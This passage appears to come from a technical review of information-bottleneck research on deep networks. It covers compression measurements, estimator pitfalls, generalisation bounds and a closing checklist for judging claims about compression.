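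The network was nevertheless clustering its inputs. After a single epoch, distances between images of the same digit were clearly separated from distances between images of different digits in the last two layers. The binned entropy of most individual neurons in the third layer also declined over training. Measuring the distances directly is therefore a better way to tell whether a large network groups its inputs by class.

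### Exact values in low-precision networks

Lorenzen and colleagues also made the quantity meaningful, by using the limited precision of computers. A standard 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, so a real network is already discrete, but at that precision layers lose almost no information. They therefore trained networks whose activations each have only 8 bits, or 256 possible values. The network rounds each activation before passing it to the next layer, so the rounding is part of the computation. I(X;T) over the 4,096 input strings then equals H(T) and can be computed exactly.

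They trained 50 networks of each type for 8,000 epochs on the original task:

| Layer | Tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier hidden layers | I(X;T) high and almost constant | I(X;T) rises, with little or no fall |
| Last hidden layer | rises, then falls | rises, with a slight further increase after about 1,800 epochs |
| Output layer | rises, then falls | rises, then falls |

The 2017 claim holds only in part. When Lorenzen and colleagues applied 30 bins to ordinary tanh networks, they reproduced both phases in every layer. In the exact calculation, they found compression only in the last hidden layer and the output, so the apparent compression in the earlier layers was an artefact of the binning.

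The negative result for ReLU is better supported. The rounding grid runs from the smallest to the largest activation in each epoch, so it adjusts as the weights grow. The hidden layers still did not compress, which resolves the concern about the fixed upper limit in the earlier experiment.

These experiments do not test whether gradient noise causes compression. Lorenzen and colleagues used Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, and did not compare it with full-batch training. The evidence that compression can occur without gradient noise comes from the full-batch experiments and the single neuron.

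In their replications with 30 bins on the ReLU network, a later layer appeared to contain more information about the label than an earlier one. The data-processing inequality rules this out for the real activations. It can happen with binned values because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's unrounded activations, which contain detail that binning discards. A plot that shows more information about the label in a deeper layer than in a shallower one therefore cannot be accurate for the real activations.

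The precision still has to be chosen, and the choice changes the result. At 32 bits, almost no information was lost between layers. At 4 bits, more layers lost information and the plots resembled the binned ones, but the networks also fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues inferred that coarse bins merge values that the network needs to keep distinct. If a phone runs a network at 8 bits, the 8-bit values are the right ones to use in the analysis.

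On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues found compression in ReLU layers only when they used a very narrow network, with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons. I(X;T) fell slightly at around epoch 1,500. This network reached about 90% accuracy, while wider networks exceeded 95% and their hidden layers kept the maximum information throughout training. Lorenzen and colleagues had hoped to settle the controversy, but acknowledged that they had not, because the answer depends on the architecture. This dependence does show that a compression phase is not a general property of training, although some networks have one.

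Researchers have since reported the two phases in larger networks. Wickstrøm and colleagues (2023) found both fitting and compression in VGG16, a 16-layer ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, using a kernel-based estimator that relies on the similarity between activations. The data-processing inequality held for all but one layer. Since VGG16 has no built-in noise, the result is best read as another finding about clustering, in which activations became more similar during training.

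### A generalised bottleneck

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, responded to these difficulties by redefining the complexity term. Their objective rewards I(Z;Y), where Z is the network's output, and penalises

(1/2N) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)].

Here N is the number of input features (such as pixels), Xᵢ is one feature, and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Q represents the network's outputs together with the labels, reweighted to emphasise pairs that occur together more often than by chance. The term is small when no single feature gives much information about Q and leaving out any one feature removes most of the information about Q. Westphal and colleagues call this **synergy**, meaning information available only from the features in combination.

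They compared the two complexity terms in small networks with tanh, ReLU, soft-plus, Swish and leaky ReLU activations. When they estimated the terms using bins, the standard term fell only for tanh, while the new term fell for all five. The new term also fell in networks that learned simple arithmetic and in ResNets (deep image networks) with 20 to 110 layers.

Whether this rescues the original claim depends on what the new term measures. The term does not include the hidden layer T, so each network has one path on the new plane, however many layers it has. Two networks that give the same outputs follow the same path, even if the hidden layers of one keep every detail of the input and those of the other discard most of the detail.

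Suppose a network receives two random binary digits as features and should output 1 when they differ. Early in training it copies the first digit, and later it gives the right answer. If we ignore the reweighting and use the output itself as Q, the new complexity term falls from 0.5 bits to 0, because the copied digit depends entirely on one feature, while the correct answer is independent of each feature taken alone. Yet the output contains exactly one bit about the input at both times, and a hidden layer may hold both digits throughout. The new term therefore falls because the output uses the features differently, even though no layer has lost any information.

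Westphal and colleagues prove that if a network predicts its training labels perfectly, the standard bottleneck objective is never larger than theirs. But two quantities can satisfy this inequality without moving together, so a fall in the new term is not evidence of a fall in I(X;T). Westphal and colleagues also take Q to be the same as Y when predictions are perfect, so the new term then depends only on the data, and further training cannot change it.

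The generalised bottleneck therefore replaces the 2017 claim with the claim that a network's outputs come to depend more on combinations of features as it learns. This may well be true and worth studying, and researchers can test it without resolving the dispute about hidden layers.

The new claim also depends on the estimator. Westphal and colleagues repeated their experiments with kernel density estimation, which smooths the data instead of binning it, and with a Gaussian copula method, which first transforms each variable to a normal distribution. For the five activation functions, the results were:

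| Estimator | Standard complexity term | New complexity term |
|---|---|---|
| Bins | falls for tanh only | falls for all five |
| Kernel density | no compression | falls for all five |
| Gaussian copula | often falls | often falls, then often rises again |

The standard term shows compression for one activation function, for none, or for many, depending on the row. The new term is more consistent in these small networks. For the ResNets, however, neither alternative estimator gave an interpretable pattern for either term, so the evidence for compression there comes only from binning. That evidence also depends on first reducing 3,072 pixel values to 50 components. With 25 components, the paths were erratic.

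Westphal and colleagues take the agreement between estimators as strong support for their theory. The experiments with small networks give the theory some support, but the ResNet results do not.

### Measuring what a decoder can recover

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a layer's input from its output. They measured the fraction of the input's variance that the decoder recovered, instead of estimating mutual information. The image networks they studied process a picture in small patches, so the decoder has to reconstruct only one patch at a time, which keeps the method practical for large networks.

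They applied it to nine networks already trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, recoverability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer that reads patches larger than one pixel to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. Much of this loss comes from the shape of the layers. Recoverability tended to be lower in layers that had to fit more independent directions of variation into fewer outputs, with correlations from −0.55 to −0.91 across networks.

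Spiridonov and colleagues also measured the same layers with random weights, to separate the effects of training and architecture. The difference between the trained and random measurements varied by architecture. Information-plane studies would benefit from a similar comparison, because a narrow layer can discard information before training begins.

The study measured all nine networks after they had finished training, so it does not show whether recoverability rises and then falls during training. One could test this by saving a network at many epochs and fitting a decoder to each copy. Such a test might detect saturation like that of the single tanh neuron, where a linear decoder recovers 99.8% of the input's variance at w = 0.1, 84% at w = 0.5 and 60% at w = 2. The decoder's score falls as the neuron saturates, requires no bins, and would not change if all the activations were multiplied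 by ten.

But a linear decoder recovers the input less well only because the relationship has become more curved. A decoder that could invert tanh exactly would recover 100% at every weight above zero, just as the exact mutual information stays at 2 bits. The test's result would therefore depend on the decoder, and a researcher would have to justify choosing it by what the next layer, or some other user of the activations, can extract from them.

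## Testing whether compression improves generalisation

A network generalises when it predicts well on examples outside its training set. Whether compression helps with this is a separate question from whether training has a compression phase, since every network could compress without benefiting from it. Saxe and colleagues treated these as two claims and concluded that neither holds in general. Westphal and colleagues note that the ReLU networks that showed no compression phase still generalised well. Compression of the kind those experiments could detect is therefore not necessary for good generalisation, though it may still help.

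### The theoretical link

A summary that keeps few details of the input has fewer ways to pick up accidents of the sample. Theorem 4 of Shamir and colleagues turns this idea into a bound. Suppose an analyst uses the same sample of m cases to choose T and to estimate I(T;Y). With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimate is at most

√(C ln(|Y|/δ)/m) × [C₁ ln m √(|T| I(X;T)) + C₂ |T|^(3/4) I(X;T)^(1/4) + C₃ Î(X;T)]

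for every possible T at once. Î(X;T) is the value of I(X;T) in the sample, C is a small constant, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend only on how common the various inputs and targets are. The bound falls as I(X;T) falls.

The proof starts from another of their bounds, in which the error is small if each label is about equally likely for every input. When a label depends strongly on the input, the inputs that receive it are distributed very differently from inputs in general. I(X;T) is the average divergence between those two distributions, so when it is low, the labels depend only weakly on the input.

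The theorem bounds the error in an information estimate, not the number of wrong predictions. A constant summary predicts nothing, but its bound is zero because its information is always correctly estimated as zero. Shamir and colleagues connect I(T;Y) to classification errors mainly for documents, where a classifier sees many words from the same class, and their argument does not carry over to a single photograph. If the classes are all equally far apart, a summary that keeps half the relevant information needs documents about twice as long to reach a similar bound on classification error.

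The constants C₁ and C₂ are also large, and they grow in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest input. For the clinic's high/low split, with a million patients and 95% confidence, the bound with the constants from the proof allows an error of about 1.4 bits in a quantity that cannot exceed 1 bit. The corresponding figure for a split fixed before seeing the data was 0.24 bits. With 4,096 equally likely inputs instead of eight, C₁ and C₂ are 512 times as large. *Recognizable Information Bottleneck* (2023) describes such guarantees as vacuous in practice, because a prohibitively large constant dominates the bound for deep networks that classify images.

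The theorem also cannot explain why a network improves during training. In the original tanh networks, the exact I(X;T) was 12 bits at every epoch, so compression could not have tightened the bound.

### Bounds for learned encoders

Shwartz-Ziv and others proposed a more direct link in 2019. The **generalisation gap** is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. They conjectured that, with n training examples, the gap is at most

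√((2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) use a counterexample by Hafez-Kolahi and others to explain why this conjecture fails. The conjecture treats the encoder, the part of the network that computes T, as if it did not depend on the training data.

Suppose an encoder memorises the yes-or-no labels of 10,000 training photographs and labels every other photograph by tossing a coin once for each. Its output is one binary digit, so I(X;T) is at most 1 bit. The conjecture would then limit the gap to 1.7 percentage points with 95% confidence. The actual gap is about 50 points, because the encoder makes no errors on the training photographs and mislabels about half of the others. Low I(X;T) therefore does not guarantee good generalisation.

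Kawaguchi and colleagues proved two bounds to replace the conjecture. If the encoder is fixed in advance, the gap is roughly at most

√((I(X;T|Y) + 1)/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. This applies, for example, when engineers take layers trained on one dataset and train only the final layers on another. I(X;T|Y), the superfluous information about the input, can be zero for a useful summary, unlike I(X;T).

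If the encoder learns from the same training set S, the main quantity in the bound becomes

I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder;S).

The added term measures how much the encoder depends on the particular examples in S. For the memorising encoder, this is about one bit per example, so the bound no longer guarantees a small generalisation gap. Compression improves the bound only if the encoder does not become correspondingly more dependent on S.

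Kawaguchi and colleagues also report that the generalisation gap correlated with superfluous information in many of their experiments. They describe reducing this information as one way to control generalisation error, but not a necessary one. Their theorem does not support the 2017 account either, because the tanh layers had at least 11 bits of superfluous information throughout training.

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, 2024) find this bound and an earlier one from 2018 unconvincing. In the earlier bound, a term proportional to the number of possible summary values usually outweighs the term containing I(X;T). They also object that I(X;T) does not measure how usable a summary is. An encoder could scramble its output with a one-to-one code that later layers could hardly undo, and I(X;T) would stay the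 same. They cite experiments in which generalisation depended on how tightly activations clustered, not on I(X;T).

Their alternative measures the description length M of the summaries of the training and test inputs together. M is a divergence between the distribution of these summaries and a reference distribution. With K classes, their bound on the gap has the form

2√((2M + K + 2)/n).

It stays finite for deterministic encoders with continuous outputs because the description may be approximate. It is still demanding, because guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points with 50,000 training images in ten classes requires M to be at most about 81 bits for the whole collection.

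*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (He et al., 2023) extends these bounds by deriving one that shrinks from each layer to the next. This result compares layers within a network, so it doesn't show that compression during training improves generalisation.

*Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) relates generalisation to the information lost in a network's irreversible operations, and reports experiments that match the theory. The preprint calls for caution because its framework relies on a misreading of the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem. Qi infers from the theorem that, when the possible outcomes are known in advance, only exponential families can be estimated consistently from samples. But the sample median consistently estimates the centre of a Cauchy distribution, and Cauchy distributions do not form an exponential family.

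### How many samples a layer needs

The bounds don't establish whether networks that compress more predict better. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) tests this on networks whose fully connected hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. A layer of d such neurons has 2^d possible patterns, so it carries at most d bits of information. I(X;T) again equals H(T), which one can estimate from how often each pattern occurs.

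A finite value can still be hard to estimate. If a layer has k possible patterns, Nothnagel and Geiger's rule requires the number of samples N to be roughly at least

k²/(log₂ k)².

This rule requires about 330 samples for seven neurons, 10,500 for ten and 2.7 billion for twenty. They therefore set the limit at ten neurons for MNIST, which has 10,000 test images, and at seven for the artificial task, which has roughly 800 validation strings. These limits are approximate because the rule comes from a result about growth rates, which does not fix the constant factor.

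With too few samples, almost every input in the sample produces a unique pattern. Each pattern then has frequency 1/N in a sample of N inputs, and the estimated entropy is log₂ N whatever the true entropy is. For 10,000 images, this ceiling is 13.3 bits, which is where the earlier MNIST measurements with two bins per neuron got stuck. Nothnagel and Geiger demonstrated the effect with 1,000 samples of independent random bits. Their estimates began to fall below the true entropy at around seven or eight bits, then levelled off near 10 while the true entropy kept rising.

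Nothnagel and Geiger also criticise earlier work for using too few samples. One study of binary networks measured layers of 20 neurons using at most 60,000 images. With the 8-bit activations that Lorenzen and colleagues used, a layer of eight neurons would require about 10³⁵ samples. That objection holds for Lorenzen and colleagues' MNIST results but not for their artificial task, where they ran all 4,096 possible inputs and had nothing to estimate. Nothnagel and Geiger could have done the same on that task and measured layers of any width.

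### Compression and accuracy in 375 networks

Nothnagel and Geiger trained networks in 125 configurations, three times each, for 3,000 epochs. They used the artificial task, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). The networks varied in the number and width of their layers, and many also varied in **weight decay**, a setting that pushes weights towards zero during training.

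To measure compression, they compared a layer's average I(X;T) over the last 50 epochs with its highest value at any epoch. Every dataset and type of experiment showed some compression, and I(X;T) fell by at least 25% in a large majority of experiments. In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, I(X;T) in the last hidden layer ended just above the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

The compression that Nothnagel and Geiger measured often did not follow the rise and fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described. In the examples they plot, I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch. A binary network with random weights already produces varied activation patterns, whereas small random weights in an ordinary network put most activations into a few bins. Their measure also counts a layer as compressed if its information falls early and then rises again without returning to its maximum.

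They then calculated a rank correlation between final I(X;T) and accuracy on the validation data. It is 1 if the networks with more information are always more accurate, and −1 if they are always less accurate. If compression helped, the correlations should be negative. These are some of the results, all for the last hidden layer:

| Dataset | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected, five hidden layers | −0.76 |
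| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5, a small image network | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with narrower layers | −0.26 (not significant) |
| Artificial task | fully connected, four hidden layers | 0.55 |
| FashionMNIST | fully connected, three hidden layers | 0.77 |
| FashionMNIST | fully connected, with a narrow middle layer | 0.86 |

Of the 19 reported correlations, 12 are significantly positive at the 5% level, four are significantly negative and three are not significant. Two of the 12 positive correlations come from layers too wide for the sample-size rule. Compression was common, but more compressed networks were not generally more accurate.

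### Compression through underfitting

A network underfits when it fails to learn the task even on its training data. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that such a network can have low I(X;T) because it has lost useful information along with the irrelevant details. In the clinic example, the high/low split and the grouping that puts patterns 1, 2, 7 and 8 together both retain 1 bit about the pattern. A doctor using the split can diagnose 85% of patients correctly, but one using the other grouping does no better than guessing.

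Underfitting probably explains the correlation of 0.86. In that group, the middle layer ranged from two to ten neurons wide, and the reported p-value is consistent with a comparison of five widths with three runs each. Two binary neurons can form only four patterns, so they cannot separate ten classes of clothing. A layer this narrow keeps both I(X;T) and accuracy low, so the network's result is little evidence of whether removing irrelevant detail helps.

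The range of weight decay tested can also change the sign of the correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy. In the narrower LeNet5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose with weight decay and then fell, while I(X;T) moved in only one direction, though the paper's text and caption disagree about which. Testing only mild settings would therefore give a correlation of the opposite sign to testing only strong ones. In the MNIST network with a correlation of −0.76, by contrast, stronger weight decay raised I(X;T) and lowered accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger found this surprising and left it for future work.

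The positive correlations are consistent with the theoretical bounds, because the bounds limit the gap between training and test performance, while the correlations use validation accuracy alone. An underfitting network can have a gap close to zero because it performs badly on both sets. Comparing I(X;T) with training accuracy as well would help separate the two explanations.

Nothnagel and Geiger acknowledge that they studied only small networks, and only the smallest layers in them. They also did not vary compression independently. Weight decay affects the whole network, so it could change accuracy in ways unrelated to I(X;T).

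Even a consistent negative correlation could arise from a common cause. In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) attribute both late compression and grokking to neural collapse, the tendency of activations from the same class to draw together late in training. Grokking is a sudden improvement in test performance long after the training loss has levelled off. If this explanation is right, reducing I(X;T) by some other method, such as adding noise, need not improve test performance.

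### Language models as lossy compression

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. In April 2026, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues argued in *Learning is Forgetting* that training such a model is a form of lossy compression. They examined copies of OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters saved during training, and compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks.

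Layers in these models have thousands of neurons, so counting activation patterns is out of the question. Conklin and colleagues used an estimator that works as follows:

1. Scale each activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random reference directions and convert the vector's similarity to each into 100 probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Average these probabilities over all the tokens in 10,000 text samples, and compute the entropy of the result.
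4. Repeat the calculation for each input token separately. The overall entropy minus the average entropy for individual tokens is the estimate of I(X;T).
5. Divide by the largest possible entropy and average over layers.

The same procedure with the following token gives I(T;Y). They repeated both calculations for sequences of two, three and four tokens.

In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, both quantities first rose, and then the information about the input fell. In the 7-billion model, this fall began as the improvement in prediction started to slow. The 1-billion model completed the first stage but did not compress much afterwards. Conklin and colleagues suggest that it was too small for the amount of data. Pythia 6.9B, a larger model from another family, was still expanding late in training, and they suggest that it had trained on too little data. Both explanations are plausible,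 but they were proposed after the results were known and need testing on new models.

Across the 47 models, those that retained less information about the current token tended to perform better on benchmarks (rank correlation −0.38). Information about the following token was almost uncorrelated with performance (0.08). The ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), called optimality, had a correlation of 0.52 with performance, but only 0.07 on a benchmark of instruction following. The strongest predictor was information about which of two answers human raters preferred (0.76). This may partly reflect correctness, since the preferred answers in that dataset were often more accurate.

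### Whether the new estimator solves the old problems

The estimate is always finite, and multiplying all the activations by ten would not change it, so growing weights cannot create or hide compression as they could with fixed bins. It also uses only 100 categories, filled from up to five million tokens. The values for one, two and three tokens settled after about 5,000 text samples, but those for four tokens remained noisy because most four-token sequences are rare.

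But it still measures a coarse version of the activations that the network doesn't use. It gives the information in a single label drawn at random according to the 100 probabilities, and this cannot exceed the information in the activations. The highest value for any finished model was 0.15 of the maximum, or about 1 bit, although the models can distinguish thousands of tokens. The estimate may therefore fall because activations for different tokens point in more similar directions, without any loss of information. Conklin and colleagues claim only that the quantity is useful for comparing models, not that it is the true entropy.

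They checked that the two stages also appeared with 50 reference directions and with other texts. The temperature, which sets how sharply the method assigns vectors to reference directions, is the closest equivalent to a bin width. They set it with a formula and did not vary it independently in their robustness checks.

Their definition of optimality is a more serious problem. They assume that the best achievable summaries satisfy I(T;Y) = I(X;T), but the true tradeoff curve is usually lower, as they concede in a footnote. In the clinic, the four pairs are the minimal sufficient statistic, yet their ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T) is only 0.405/2, or 0.20. A low score therefore does not mean that a summary is inefficient, and two models with equally efficient summaries can score differently.

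I(T;Y) can rise above the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) when X is only the current token, because the activations also depend on earlier tokens. Suppose a text consists of two random binary digits followed by a repeat of the first. If a model at the second digit stores only the first, its activations contain no information about the current token and one bit about the next. The data-processing inequality rules this out only if X includes everything the model has read. With short sequences, the ratio therefore also reflects how much the model uses earlier context. Conklin and colleagues themselves found that better models devote relatively more of their information to context.

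The correlation of 0.52 is still interesting because the measure uses ordinary web text and no benchmark questions. But the 47 models differ in training data and methods as well as in compression, and models from the same family are not independent cases. Adjusting for the number of parameters, as Conklin and colleagues also did, does not remove these differences. They propose using the ratio to decide when to stop training, which would test its predictive value. Testing whether compression causes better performance would require training models that differ only in how much they compress.

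### A checklist for claims about compression

1. **Is the quantity finite, and can it change?** For a deterministic network with continuous activations, ask what noise, rounding or binning makes I(X;T) finite. If the network itself does not include that step, the result describes the researcher's coarse version of the layer.
2. **Does the estimator have enough samples?** Compare the reported values with log₂ N. If they are close, the estimate has probably saturated. For a method based on pattern frequencies, also compare N with the number of possible patterns, unless the researchers ran every possible input.
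3. **Did the researchers vary the bin width or noise level?** The same applies to any other setting that controls how finely the method distinguishes activations. A fall in I(X;T) that appears at only one setting is weak evidence of compression.
4. **Have they ruled out underfitting?** Look for training accuracy and test accuracy separately, and for I(T;Y) on held-out data. If all three fall along with I(X;T), the layer is losing useful information.
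5. **Did they manipulate compression or only observe it?** A correlation across different networks may come from their size, data or weight decay. An experiment should change I(X;T) directly, for example with a penalty during training, and keep everything else the same. It should also include a comparison penalty that limits the weights without targeting I(X;T), since almost any restriction on a network can reduce overfitting.
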